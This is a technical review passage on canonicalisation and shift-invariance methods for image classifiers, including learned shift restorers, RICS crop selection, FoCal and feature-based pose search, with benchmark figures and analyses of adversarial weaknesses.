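The restorer columns are constant because of the architecture. The classifier receives the same restored image whatever the shift, so it gives the same answer. An untrained estimator with random circular filters would also produce a constant column, but probably with much lower accuracy, because it would move each digit to a consistent but arbitrary place. Training affects how high the accuracy is, and the best measure of this effect is the small drop in accuracy on unshifted images.

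This loss does not measure how often the estimated shift was exactly right. LeNet-5 still scores 98.21% when digits move by up to a pixel, so its 98.59% with the restorer could come from many one-pixel errors or a few large ones. Wang, Yu and Gao report classification accuracy and show example pictures, but give no error rate for the estimated shifts.

The constant column does have a practical advantage, because random shifts understate what an attacker can do. In their introduction, Wang, Yu and Gao report that translations of at most three pixels can lower the MNIST classifier's accuracy by more than 59 points, whereas random shifts in that range lower it by less than 12. With the restorer, accuracy is the same under the worst shift as under the average shift, so 98.59% is also the robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the whole system and may apply any whole-pixel cyclic translation.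 This equality follows from a property of g alone and holds for any classifier f, so a tester can establish this one kind of security without attacking f(g(x)).

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) prove that a preprocessor can reach 100% robustness to whole-pixel cyclic translations with any fixed scoring rule, learned or not. The preprocessor scores every cyclic crop of the image, including those that wrap around the edges, and passes the highest-scoring one to the classifier. A shifted image has the same set of cyclic crops, so the preprocessor selects the same one, again barring ties.

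On ImageNet, the restorer ran in front of DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images. Accuracy was 83.93% with a simple blob-detecting filter as the scoring rule and 83.77% with a filter of random numbers, compared with 84.1% for DINOv2 alone. The random filter cannot locate the object, so its success must come from DINOv2's tolerance of odd framing. The trained estimator has a real advantage with a classifier as sensitive to position as LeNet-5, which needs the image returned to its standard position.

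Wang, Yu and Gao did not test on ImageNet, and they list the computational difficulty of training on large datasets as a limitation. With their CIFAR-10 settings, a 224-by-224 colour image would require only about 33 million multiplications. The obstacle may be that ImageNet photographs need a much larger estimator.

Other researchers had already achieved exact cyclic invariance on ImageNet by changing the classifier. Shifman and Weiss quote 67.6% accuracy and perfect consistency for a ResNet-18 with Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive sampling. Wang, Yu and Gao do not compare their restorer with this method. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports a transformer whose predictions are more than 99% consistent under whole-pixel and half-pixel cyclic shifts, including on CIFAR-10. The restorer can undo only whole-pixel shifts because it reads the shift from a position on the pixel grid.

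### Borders and other clues to position

All of these tests use cyclic translations. A network that is invariant to cyclic translations is not reliably invariant to realistic ones, where content leaves the frame. Shifman and Weiss tested a network built to be invariant to cyclic translations. For about 10% of the test images, a realistic one-pixel shift could still alter the network's representation enough that a different image in a reference set became the most similar.

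The two datasets may also make the shift unusually easy to estimate. Every MNIST digit has a standard position. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe scaling each digit to fit a 20-by-20 box and placing its centre of mass at the centre of a 28-by-28 image. After enlargement to 32 by 32, at least nine rows and nine columns are blank. A short program could probably undo a cyclic shift without any learning, by cutting the image at its widest blank band and recentring the digit. Wang, Yu and Gao do not report such a baseline.

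Photographs have no comparable standard position. A dog can be anywhere in the picture, so its location is not evidence of a shift. But the CIFAR-10 images in this experiment have a black border four pixels wide on each side. On a grid that wraps around, opposite borders meet to form two black bands, one horizontal and one vertical, each eight pixels wide. A cyclic shift moves these bands with the photograph, so finding them determines the shift exactly. The trained estimator plausibly relies on the bands, given that it has so few weights and lowers accuracy by only 0.03 points, but this is an inference. Repeating the experiment without the border would show whether it relies on them.

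Ordinary convolutional networks readily use borders to determine position. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) reports that networks could still identify the absolute location of content far from the image boundary as the border around it grew wider. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) finds that position information spreads across the whole image from zero padding and borders. In those studies, the zeros came largely from padding inside the networks' layers. Circular filters add no padding, so any clue to position that the restorer uses must be in the image, and a black frame is the most regular feature that all the images share.

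The black border also makes shifts of up to four pixels milder than they sound, because the photograph stays complete. Part of it wraps around to the other side only when the shift exceeds four pixels. Such a restorer would find no displaced border in images from a turning camera, because the border is added after the picture is taken.

*Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (Dinh and Deny, 2026) gives some idea of how difficult the task is when the background contains no information about the shift. In a test of a related method, Dinh and Deny placed blue MNIST digits on random black-and-white checkerboards and shifted the digits cyclically in steps of two pixels, keeping the background fixed. Their system converts the image to 70 numbers, applies each possible inverse shift to those numbers and picks the one whose result is closest to a stored reference example. The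 encoder and classifier learn together, so the system is not a separate preprocessor.

With 2,000 reference examples, this system found the correct horizontal shift 82.8% of the time, compared with 65.7% with 100 examples and 85.4% with 5,000. Classification accuracy with 2,000 examples was 93.0%, about two points below the 95.1% reached when the experimenters supplied the true shift. This gap can't be compared directly with Wang, Yu and Gao's 0.3 points because the data and method differ, but the result fits the view that plain backgrounds make the problem easier.

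### Rotated digits

Wang, Yu and Gao also applied the restorer to rotation by converting the digits to polar coordinates, so that a rotation becomes a shift. They show the first 24 MNIST test digits, each rotated by three different angles. Most come back upright. One exception is a rotated 9 that looks more like an upright 6, which the restorer leaves that way. They report no classification accuracy for rotation, and the abstract of the ICONIP 2023 conference version mentions only translation.

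They attribute the failures to MNIST not being aperiodic under rotation, since some digits resemble rotated versions of others and people write the same digit at different angles. Strictly, aperiodicity only excludes exact copies, and a handwritten 6 is almost never an exact rotated copy of a 9. The theorem could therefore still apply, and its enormous network would tell the two apart by a single binary digit. A small trained network has to generalise from similar shapes, so near-copies cause it almost as much trouble as exact copies.

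A better estimator could not fully solve this problem, because when an image could be an upright 6 or an inverted 9, the pixels don't determine which rotation to undo. Dinh and Deny left the digit 9 out of their experiments for this reason. Even so, with 2,000 references and rotations in steps of 36°, their system found the correct angle only 71.5% of the time. Accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 95.8% when the true angle was used. This loss was much larger than for translation.

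### Small pixel changes that move the whole image

Wang, Yu and Gao report no results against norm-bounded attacks. Their method gives no protection against them, because shifting an image does not remove a perturbation. If an attacker adds δ to an unshifted image x and the estimated shift stays at 0, the classifier receives x + δ unchanged. An oblivious attack is therefore as effective as it would be without the restorer, provided that δ doesn't happen to alter the estimate.

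The restorer could even weaken the system, because it makes f(g(x)) invariant to cyclic shifts. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) prove in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that a linear classifier with this invariance can only use the sum of the pixel values. They consider two images of d pixels that are all zeros except for one pixel in the same place, which is 1 in the first image and −1 in the second. An unrestricted linear classifier can separate them by a margin of 2, but the invariant one has a margin of only 2/√d, which is 0.0625 for a 32-by-32 image.

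Singla and colleagues also found the effect in trained networks. On MNIST, they varied one convolutional network's shift invariance by changing its circular padding. Accuracy under PGD fell as the share of answers unchanged by a random shift rose from 18% to 98%. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet was less invariant than several ResNets and lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger, though these networks differ in many other ways.

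The proof does not extend to a restorer, because adding one makes the system nonlinear even if f is linear. A white dot and a black dot are always at least √2 apart, wherever they are placed, so a nonlinear classifier can be invariant and still keep the two classes well separated at any image size. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) treats symmetry as an aid to robustness rather than a weakness. It proposes rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to improve robustness without adversarial training, and evaluates them on CIFAR-10 with one-step and PGD attacks. None of these experiments includes a restorer.

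A more specific danger is that the attacker can target the estimate. Return to the four-pixel estimator with template (1, 0, 0.9, 0), where shift 0 beats shift 2 by 1.81 to 1.80. Suppose the attacker changes the image from (1, 0, 0.9, 0) to (0.94, 0, 0.96, 0). The matches become

- shift 0: 0.94 + 0.9 × 0.96 = 1.804
- shift 2: 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.96 = 1.806.

Shift 2 now wins, so the restorer moves the image by two places, half its width. No pixel changed by more than 0.06.

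The move is nearly harmless here because no pixel in the restored image, (0.96, 0, 0.94, 0), differs from the original by more than 0.04. When an image is its own template, the gap between the match at shift 0 and the match at shift M is half the squared ℓ₂ distance between the image and its shifted copy, so a small gap means that the two look alike.

An unseen image lacks this protection because the template belongs to a different image. Suppose the same estimator receives the image (0.61, 0.3, 0.60, 0). Shift 0 scores 1.150 and shift 2 scores 1.149, so the restorer leaves the image unchanged. If the attacker changes the image by 0.01 to (0.60, 0.3, 0.61, 0), shift 2 scores higher by the same margin and the restorer returns (0.61, 0, 0.60, 0.3). The value 0.3 moves from the second pixel to the fourth, so g turns a change of 0.01 into one of 0.3. The attacker's change is well below the usual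 budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. A restorer cannot avoid such jumps altogether, but its design affects how many real images lie close to one.

The network in the existence proof would be especially vulnerable to small changes in pixel values because it compares binary digits, and a change of one grey level can flip all eight digits of a pixel. For the trained six-layer estimator, the relevant measure is the gap between the largest and second-largest outputs on test images, which Wang, Yu and Gao do not report.

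An adaptive attacker could compute gradients through F, since it consists of filters and ReLU and only the choice of its largest output is discontinuous. The attacker can pick a shift M at which the classifier does badly and run PGD to increase F(x + δ)[M] − F(x + δ)[0] until the output at M is the largest. Attacks on object trackers work in much the same way. Some trackers follow an object through a video by finding the peak of a response map, as the restorer does with the output of F. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking* (2020) describes a loss that raises the highest response away from the object above the highest response on it. The predicted position then drifts a little in each frame until the tracker loses the object. A restorer handles each image separately, so the attacker would have to move the peak far enough within a single image.

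## Choosing a crop to cancel camera shifts

A restorer cannot fully undo a realistic translation, because part of the scene leaves the frame as the camera turns. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss measured how much these translations disturb modern classifiers. Their crop-scoring preprocessor cuts a smaller crop out of the image instead of trying to undo the shift. It is meant to pick the same piece of the scene wherever the camera was pointing.

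### How often one pixel matters

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss tested convolutional networks on small shifts. In some tests, they shrank each picture and embedded it in a larger frame, a format the networks had not seen in training.

Shifman and Weiss used the ordinary ImageNet procedure instead, which resizes each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out a 224-by-224 window. Moving the window one pixel to the right drops a column of pixels on the left and adds one on the right. They used 1,000 pictures in which the object stays inside every window, so a failure can't be due to the object leaving the frame.

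They report two measures:

- Consistency is the probability that a random shift of the allowed size leaves the output unchanged.
- Worst-case robustness, which they call adversarial robustness, is the share of images whose output no allowed shift can change.

There are eight one-pixel shifts, counting diagonals. If a classifier's output for an image changes under only one of them, the image is still mostly consistent on average, but it counts as a complete failure in the worst-case measure. Neither measure depends on the correct label, so a classifier that makes the same mistake at every shift scores perfectly.

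The output can be the class label or the nearest neighbour, which is the picture, among 1,300 others of the same class, with the most similar internal representation in the network. Some one-pixel shift changed the nearest neighbour for 37.6% of images with DINOv2 and 43.0% with OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned pictures. The figure was 10.2% for an alias-free convolutional network, which is designed to be invariant to cyclic translations by filtering out false fine detail.

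The nearest-neighbour test is demanding because many of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar to a given image, so a slight change in the representation can reorder them. The class label changed much less often, for 6.5% of images with DINOv2, 14.6% with OpenCLIP and 2.7% with the alias-free network. These lower figures are the relevant ones when only a label is needed, but the nearest-neighbour figures matter more for image search and other tasks that use the representation.

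The failures also cluster on particular images. A random one-pixel shift left DINOv2's nearest neighbour unchanged 84.8% of the time. The neighbour stayed the same under all eight shifts for 62.4% of images, compared with the roughly 27% expected if failures were independent.

### Selecting the crop

The preprocessor is called Robust Inference by Crop Selection, or RICS. For an image n pixels wide and a crop k pixels wide, it works as follows:

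1. Score every k-by-k crop with a fixed function of its pixels.
2. Keep only crops that score higher than all eight of their neighbours, and ignore those at the edge of the image.
3. Pass the highest-scoring remaining crop to the classifier.

Suppose a scene is a single row of pixels with values 4, 5, 4, 9, 4, 5, 5, 6. The camera captures seven pixels at a time, and each crop has three. A crop's score is twice its middle pixel minus the two outer ones, and the classifier receives the crop with the highest score. In the first view, 4, 5, 4, 9, 4, 5, 5, that crop is (4, 9, 4), with a score of 10. After the camera moves one pixel to the right, the view is 5, 4, 9, 4, 5, 5, 6, and (4, 9, 4) still scores highest. The classifier receives the same three pixels both times, although the view has lost a 4 and gained a 6.

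The score only has to lead to the same crop each time. Shifman and Weiss tried a blob-detecting score that uses a wide "Mexican hat" filter, then a narrower one if no crop scores higher than all its neighbours. Their random score takes the crop's dot product with a filter of random numbers, then applies a modulo function, which scatters the scores by keeping only the remainder after division.

The second step, ignoring edge crops, matters most for a smooth score like the Mexican hat. If a blob lies partly outside the frame, the best available crop is at the edge, and a small camera movement exposes a slightly better one.

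RICS requires no training and doesn't use the classifier to choose a crop. With n = 224 and k = 140, there are 85 crop positions along each side, so RICS computes 7,225 scores per image, each a single dot product, and runs the classifier once.

### The guarantee

Let m = n − k + 1 be the number of crop positions along each side. An attacker may shift the camera by up to d pixels in each direction. Across all these shifts, the views contain (m + 2d)² different crops. Of these, (m − 2d)² appear in every view, because shifts can remove up to d positions from either end of each side.

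Suppose the highest-scoring of all (m + 2d)² crops is one that appears in every view. RICS then selects it every time and the attacker fails. If the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop, this happens with probability (m − 2d)²/(m + 2d)². Therefore

P(attacker succeeds) ≤ 1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2d)/(n − k + 1 + 2d))².

For n = 224, k = 140 and d = 1, the fraction is 83/87 and its square is 0.910, so RICS guarantees 91.0% robustness to one-pixel shifts. This means the attacker succeeds on at most 9.0% of images. The guarantee falls to 75.4% for shifts of up to three pixels, 62.3% for five and 42.3% for nine.

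Measured robustness was higher, because the classifier often gives the same output even when the crop changes. With RICS in front of DINOv2, the nearest neighbour stayed the same under every one-pixel shift for about 95% of images, and under every shift of up to nine pixels for 61% to 63%.

The guarantee depends on the highest score being equally likely to fall anywhere. This is plausible for the scattered random score, but harder to justify for a blob detector applied to photographs, because people usually put the subject near the middle. The formula also ignores the exclusion of edge crops, but accounting for it only lowers the figure from 91.0% to 90.8%. The guarantee is an average over images. A defender can't use it to certify a particular picture, because the strip just outside the frame might contain a crop with a higher score.

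Smaller crops give a stronger guarantee but show the classifier less of the scene. At k = 200 the guarantee for one-pixel shifts is 72.6%. In a 224-pixel image, even a crop of a single pixel would guarantee only 96.5% worst-case robustness, or 98.2% consistency. A higher guarantee requires larger images, despite the abstract's claim of "any desired level of consistency".

In the cyclic version of RICS, which also scores wrap-around crops, every view contains all the crops, so the fraction is 1 and robustness is 100%. This holds wherever the highest score falls and for any crop size. The crops therefore need not be small, which may be why DINOv2 loses so little accuracy with the cyclic version.

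### The cost depends on the classifier

According to the abstract, realistic robustness lowers accuracy by about 1%. The full results, in per cent, show a wider range. Robustness here means that no one-pixel shift changes the nearest neighbour.

| Classifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy, Mexican hat | Accuracy, random score | Robustness alone | Robustness, Mexican hat | Robustness, random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
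| DINOv2 | 84.11 | 82.43 | 82.66 | 62.42 | 95.14 | 94.73 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33 | 65.75 | 67.77 | 57.01 | 94.63 | 95.15 |
| ConvNext-L | 83.47 | 78.93 | 78.10 | 65.58 | 94.98 | 94.48 |
| ConvNext-T | 78.29 | 72.87 | 73.31 | 59.16 | 94.30 | 93.47 |

DINOv2 loses about 1.5 points of accuracy, while both ConvNext models, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with ordinary supervision, lose about 5. The accuracy loss varies presumably because some models classify tight or badly centred crops better than others. The robustness gain is similar for all four models, as expected from a guarantee that doesn't depend on the classifier. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, RICS raised DINOv2's robustness from 74.9% to about 97% and lowered its accuracy by 1 to 3.5 points.

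With ConvNext-L, RICS adds at most about one point of worst-case accuracy under one-pixel shifts and may reduce it, which is discouraging for someone who needs only correct labels. Without RICS, these shifts can change the model's label for 5.65% of images. Even if all of those labels were correct before the shift, the model would still be right under every shift for at least 77.8% of images. With RICS, it is right for at most 78.9%, its accuracy on unshifted images.

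The corresponding ranges for DINOv2 are 77.6% to 84.1% alone and 81.2% to 82.4% with the Mexican hat score. RICS could help or hurt with DINOv2, and Shifman and Weiss don't report the combined figure that would show which. RICS is easier to justify when a stable representation matters in itself.

### Networks built to be invariant

DINOv2 with the cyclic version of RICS reaches 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, more than any of the shift-invariant networks that Shifman and Weiss list. Versions of ResNet-18 with adaptive or learned polyphase sampling reach at most 69.1%, polyphase transformers at most 79.9%, and the alias-free convolutional network 82.1%.

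Much of this lead comes from DINOv2 itself. RICS with ConvNext-L reaches 81.8%, slightly below the alias-free network, which uses the smaller ConvNext-T design. The advantage of RICS is that it can use the best available classifier without retraining it.

*Alias-Free ViT* compares the two architectural methods more fairly because it trained three versions of the same transformer, XCiT-Small. The worst-case columns show the percentage of ImageNet images that the network labels correctly under every cyclic shift tested, up to six pixels in whole-pixel steps or three pixels in half-pixel steps.

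| Version | Clean accuracy | Worst case, whole pixels | Worst case, half pixels | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 69 |
| Polyphase | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 487 |

Both methods lose less than a point of clean accuracy and gain about ten points of worst-case accuracy. Only the alias-free version keeps nearly all of that gain under half-pixel shifts, but it takes seven times as long to train as the ordinary one. It was also the most robust of the models tested under realistic translations. The paper notes that moving the input to a canonical position would in theory make an equivariant network unnecessary, but it doesn't test such a preprocessor.

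Shifman and Weiss compared RICS with the alias-free convolutional network on realistic translations. RICS with DINOv2 was more robust at every shift size. With ConvNext-T, which is closer in design to the alias-free network, the result depended on the size of the shift. At one pixel, RICS kept the label unchanged for about 98% of images, against 97.3% for the alias-free network. At nine pixels, the figures were 83% for RICS and 87.7% for the alias-free network. The alias-free network was also slightly more accurate on unshifted images, at 74.9% against about 73%. The alias-free architecture therefore looks better when model size is fixed and camera movements are larger.

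### Shift sensitivity in newer models

Larger and newer models are still sensitive to small shifts. Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) shifted each picture cyclically to the left and right by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four. At least one of these shifts changed the answer for 19% of pictures with GPT-4o, 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11% with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Any single shift changed only 4% to 8% of answers, depending on the model.

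These models are no longer the latest, but *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with Qwen3-VL-2B. Individual cyclic shifts changed 6.2% of its multiple-choice answers, and 16.8% of pictures had at least one shift that changed the answer. Of 27,944 shifted pictures, 694 went from a right answer to a wrong one and 618 went the other way. Average accuracy therefore fell by only about 0.3 percentage points, so measuring it alone would miss most of the changes.

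The larger models weren't more stable either. Across all of Wani and colleagues' perturbations, which also included rotations and misleading text, the answer changed for 37.6% of pictures with the 2-billion-parameter model, 47.6% with the 4-billion one and 39.7% with the 8-billion one.

This happens partly because vision transformers cut an image into a grid of square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. A shift of a few pixels changes which pixels share a patch. Shifman and Weiss noticed that DINOv2's confidence in the correct label rose and fell regularly as the window moved, and they attribute this to the patches.

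Ercan (2026, *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*) reduced this effect by running a model with the patch grid at four positions, half a patch apart, and averaging the results. The tests covered tasks such as labelling every pixel of a street scene, rather than whole-image classification. Averaging raised a DINOv3 model's score on street scenes from 52.9 to 53.5, but increased the time per image from 21 to 88 milliseconds. When RICS finds the same crop, it fixes the patch grid's position relative to the scene and runs the classifier only once.

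*What DINO saw* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a segmentation test, in which rolling the image cyclically lowered DINOv2's score only from 0.762 to 0.760. But an average can hide changes in individual predictions, as it did for Qwen3-VL-2B. The test also rolled the model's features back afterwards, which may mean that the image moved by whole patches. If so, the contents of each patch stayed the same.

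None of these papers tests crop selection with a vision-language model. It could be riskier there than in classification, because the crop might exclude what the question is about.

### Shifts between pixels and altered pixels

RICS handles only whole-pixel shifts. Real cameras also move by fractions of a pixel, which slightly changes every pixel value and therefore every score. The Mexican hat score averages over a wide area, so its ranking of crops should be fairly stable. The random score is less stable, because the modulo function can turn a small change into a large one. Shifman and Weiss suggest enlarging the image before scoring its crops, but leave this for future work.

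They also assume that the attacker can only move the camera. An attacker who can alter pixels has two ways around RICS. The simpler one is to attack the classifier through the selected crop. Cropping removes none of the perturbation inside the crop, and RICS chooses the crop by a fixed rule, so an adaptive attacker can work out which crop it will select, run PGD on that crop, and check that RICS still selects it afterwards.

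An experiment with vision-language models suggests that an oblivious attacker may do worse. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) made norm-bounded perturbations for unshifted images and then cyclically shifted the attacked images. In their example from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a three-pixel shift restored the right answer, but a shift of 14 pixels, one patch width, did not. Across three models, most shifts that were not a multiple of the patch width weakened the attacks substantially and left clean accuracy fairly stable. A crop chosen by RICS will usually start partway through a patch of the original grid, so it may disrupt an oblivious attack in the same way, although an adaptive attacker can align the perturbation with the crop.

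The other way to get around RICS is to change which crop it selects. With k = 140 and three colour channels, each crop has 58,800 values. For the random score, if pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the filter's random numbers have a standard deviation of 1, the dot product before the modulo step typically has a size of at most about 240. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the target crop's pixel values where the filter is positive and lower them where it is negative. Ignoring pixels already near 0 or 1, this increases that crop's dot product by about 1,470, while the dot products of other crops typically change by less than 10. The modulo step doesn't prevent this attack, since the attacker can adjust the size of the change until the remainder is as high as possible. A perturbation within the usual budget could therefore make RICS select almost any crop, including one that the classifier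 gets wrong.

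## Undoing rotation, scale and viewpoint before a pretrained model

RICS can score crops with random numbers because a classifier such as DINOv2 recognises an object almost anywhere in the frame. Classifiers handle rotation less well because they are trained mostly on upright pictures. If a preprocessor turned every version of a photograph to the same arbitrary angle, the classifier's answers would be consistent, but many would be wrong. Canonicalisation for a pretrained classifier therefore needs a score that favours images like those in its training data.

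### Choosing the most typical version

Let T be a set of transformations, such as rotations. Let E be a function, called an energy, that is low for typical images and high for odd ones. The preprocessor applies every transformation in T and keeps the result with the lowest energy:

g(x) = t*(x), where t* is the t in T that minimises E(t(x)).

Suppose T contains rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a photograph has energy 2 when upright, 5 and 6 on its two sides, and 4 upside down. The preprocessor returns the upright photograph unchanged because it has the lowest energy. If the input is upside down, the four candidates are the same images in a different order, so the preprocessor still returns the upright one. This only requires one of the four images to have lower energy than the others, so the energy function needs no special symmetry.

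The argument is exact for quarter turns of a square image but only approximate for most other transformations:

- With eight rotations 45° apart, an image that arrives tilted by 22.5° can get no closer to upright than 22.5°. Turning a square photograph by anything other than a quarter turn also cuts off corners and requires interpolation.
- Scale has no natural limits, so the developer has to choose a range to search.
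- A change of viewpoint can't be undone exactly, because one photograph doesn't show the far side of an object. Converting the image to polar coordinates, which turns rotation into a shift, doesn't help here either.

### From spatial transformers to search

The spatial transformer network of Jaderberg and colleagues (2015) predicts a transformation instead of searching for one. A small network takes the image and outputs the transformation's parameters. A general affine transformation, which can combine rotation, scaling, shear and translation, has six. A sampling step then applies the transformation to the image and passes the result to the classifier. Every step has a gradient, so the classification loss can train both networks together. But nothing forces the predicted angle to change by 30° when the image turns by 30°. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization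 using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, describe such predictions as potentially fragile even with modern networks.

Kaba and colleagues (2023) trained a network to compute an energy for each transformation, then chose the transformation with the lowest energy. Mondal and colleagues (2023) added a training term that pushes the chosen pose towards the usual pose in the training data, so that a pretrained classifier receives images like those it was trained on.

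This term assumes that the training pictures share a pose, but Schmidt and Stober (2025) point out in *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* that real collections rarely do. Every few epochs, they re-align the training images with the highest loss. On rotated bird photographs, this matched a classifier trained with rotated copies. On moths, accuracy did not peak for untransformed images, which Schmidt and Stober take as a sign that the canonicaliser alters pictures that need no correction. They train the canonicaliser jointly with the classifier, so it is not a separate module.

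More recent methods skip the training and search for a good transformation for each image as it arrives. They work with ordinary networks, but *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* (2026) notes that they must minimise highly rugged energy functions, in which a search can easily get stuck.

### FoCal: scoring with a separate model

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents FoCal, a method that generates versions of an image, ranks them by energy and passes the best one to the classifier. FoCal computes the energy using existing large models trained on internet images.

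One part of the energy comes from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches text. FoCal uses it to compare the image with each class name, and in the rotation tests this energy is the mean similarity minus half the largest similarity. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and horse. If an upright dog scores 0.30, 0.12 and 0.12, its energy is 0.18 − 0.15 = 0.03. If the same dog on its side scores 0.20, 0.14 and 0.14, its energy is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. FoCal favours the upright version because its energy is lower.

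The other part comes from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. FoCal adds noise to a candidate, has the model predict that noise, and uses the squared error as the energy. The error tends to be smaller for images that resemble the model's training data. In one comparison, CLIP alone picked the correct rotation 68.9% of the time, the diffusion model alone 82.7%, and the two together 89.5%.

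The ImageNet tests used only CLIP, to save computation, so they may understate the full method's performance. Singhal and colleagues placed the same scorer in front of three classifiers without retraining them, and rotated each image by a random multiple of 45°. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Its last column shows the accuracy each classifier would reach if the preprocessor were given the true angle.

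| Classifier | Upright, alone | Upright, FoCal | Rotated, alone | Rotated, FoCal | Rotated, true angle known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| ViT | 79.4 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

(The paper's text gives 71.9 rather than 71.2 for the ViT on rotated images.)

FoCal raises ResNet-50's accuracy on rotated images by 13.4 points but lowers it on upright ones by 8.9 points. Most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong angle. When the true angle is known, rotating and cropping lower accuracy by only 2.5 points, from 73.3% to 70.8%. FoCal's accuracy is 8.4 points below that. If FoCal is applied to every image, it improves ResNet-50's overall accuracy only when more than about 40% of images are at a random angle. For the CLIP classifier the threshold is about 22%, partly because FoCal lowers its accuracy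 on upright images so little.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because FoCal searches the same eight angles that the test uses. One candidate is therefore always exactly upright, which wouldn't be true of photographs taken at arbitrary angles.

FoCal also beat Mondal and colleagues' trained canonicaliser on rotated ImageNet images, by 62.4% to 59.2% with ResNet-50. That canonicaliser was trained on STL10, a much smaller dataset, so the comparison mainly measures how well it transfers. On CIFAR-10, against a canonicaliser trained for that dataset, FoCal led by only 95.6% to 95.1%. In a preliminary CIFAR-10 experiment with a small ResNet, training the classifier on rotated images worked about as well as FoCal, with 72.0% accuracy on rotated test images against FoCal's 72.1%. Combining the two gave 73.2%.

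### Changing the viewpoint

To correct for viewpoint, FoCal needs views of the object from other sides. Singhal and colleagues used TRELLIS, a generative model that builds a three-dimensional object from one picture. They rendered the object from 60 directions and kept the view with the lowest energy. On a collection of computer-generated objects, accuracy from the worst viewpoint rose from 12.0% to 62.0%, though accuracy fell somewhat for views that were already good.

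The results on video frames of real objects are harder to interpret because Singhal and colleagues selected frames where the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 0.3. Almost any change can help on frames chosen because the classifier fails. Accuracy was 5.7% without preprocessing and 49.5% with FoCal, but rotating the picture at random gave 38.8%. Always rendering the TRELLIS object from one fixed direction gave 45.9%, so only the remaining 3.6 points can be credited to FoCal's choice of view.

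Viewpoint correction is also slow, taking 13.3 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. The eight-angle rotation search with CLIP takes about half a second on an older card and needs about eight times the computation of running CLIP once. Adding five diffusion steps for each angle would raise the computation to about 56 times that of a single CLIP run.

### Scoring with the classifier's own features

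Researchers have developed many out-of-distribution scores, which measure how far an input lies from a classifier's training data. Lindner and colleagues used these scores as the energy. They tested about twenty scores and nine search methods, none of which requires retraining the classifier.

The best scores compare a candidate's internal features with stored features of training images. For the ImageNet classifier, the method works as follows:

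1. Run about 86,000 training images through the classifier and store their features.
2. Rotate the incoming image to 17 equally spaced angles.
3. At each angle, compute the image's features and predicted class.
4. Measure the average distance to the nearest stored images of that class, and keep the angle with the smallest distance.

The test set was the rotation part of SI-Score, which places ImageNet objects on new backgrounds at various angles. ResNet-50 labelled 48.0% of these images correctly on its own and 60.7% with this preprocessor. Averaging the classifier's predictions over 16 rotations gave 54.9%. An energy computed from ResNet-50's output scores (logits) gave only 48.3%. Such an energy mostly favours confident predictions, which can be wrong when an object is on its side.

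FoCal's CLIP energy also uses class scores, yet it helped ResNet-50 considerably on rotated ImageNet images. Another model's confidence may therefore indicate orientation better than the classifier's own, though the comparison is rough because the test sets and formulas differ.

The layout of the features also affects accuracy. Keeping a coarse three-by-three layout gave 60.7% accuracy on SI-Score. Averaging the features over the whole image, which discards their locations, lowered this to 57.8%.

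A lower score doesn't always mean higher accuracy. In one test on handwritten characters, a search that varied one parameter at a time came closer to the lowest possible score than random search followed by local refinement, but gave lower accuracy (83.0% against 88.0%). The most typical-looking version of a character can be a different character. For example, an N turned on its side becomes a Z.

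Lindner and colleagues also searched over scale and shear on several smaller datasets. Limiting the range of the search improved accuracy, especially with the logit energy, which doesn't reliably rise as the distortion becomes extreme.

### Leaving typical images alone

Transforming every input lowers accuracy on images that were already in a good pose. On untransformed data, Lindner and colleagues' always-on method scored well below the unmodified classifier. Retraining did much better on both untransformed and transformed images, as the accuracies below (in per cent) show. EMNIST adds letters to MNIST's digits, and the transformed images combine rotation, scaling and shear.

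| Dataset | Search, untransformed | Search, transformed | Retrained, untransformed | Retrained, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.1 | 89.8 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| EMNIST | 64.4 | 56.1 | 83.2 | 82.1 |

To limit the damage, Lindner and colleagues add two gates. The first runs the search only if the image's out-of-distribution score exceeds a threshold. The second keeps the new version only if its score is lower than the original's. On EMNIST and on ModelNet10, a set of three-dimensional shapes, the gated system kept most of the accuracy on untransformed inputs and greatly improved accuracy on transformed ones. The improvement was smaller than with the always-on version, because some transformed inputs score below the threshold and are not searched. The trade-off was less favourable on hand-drawn sketches.

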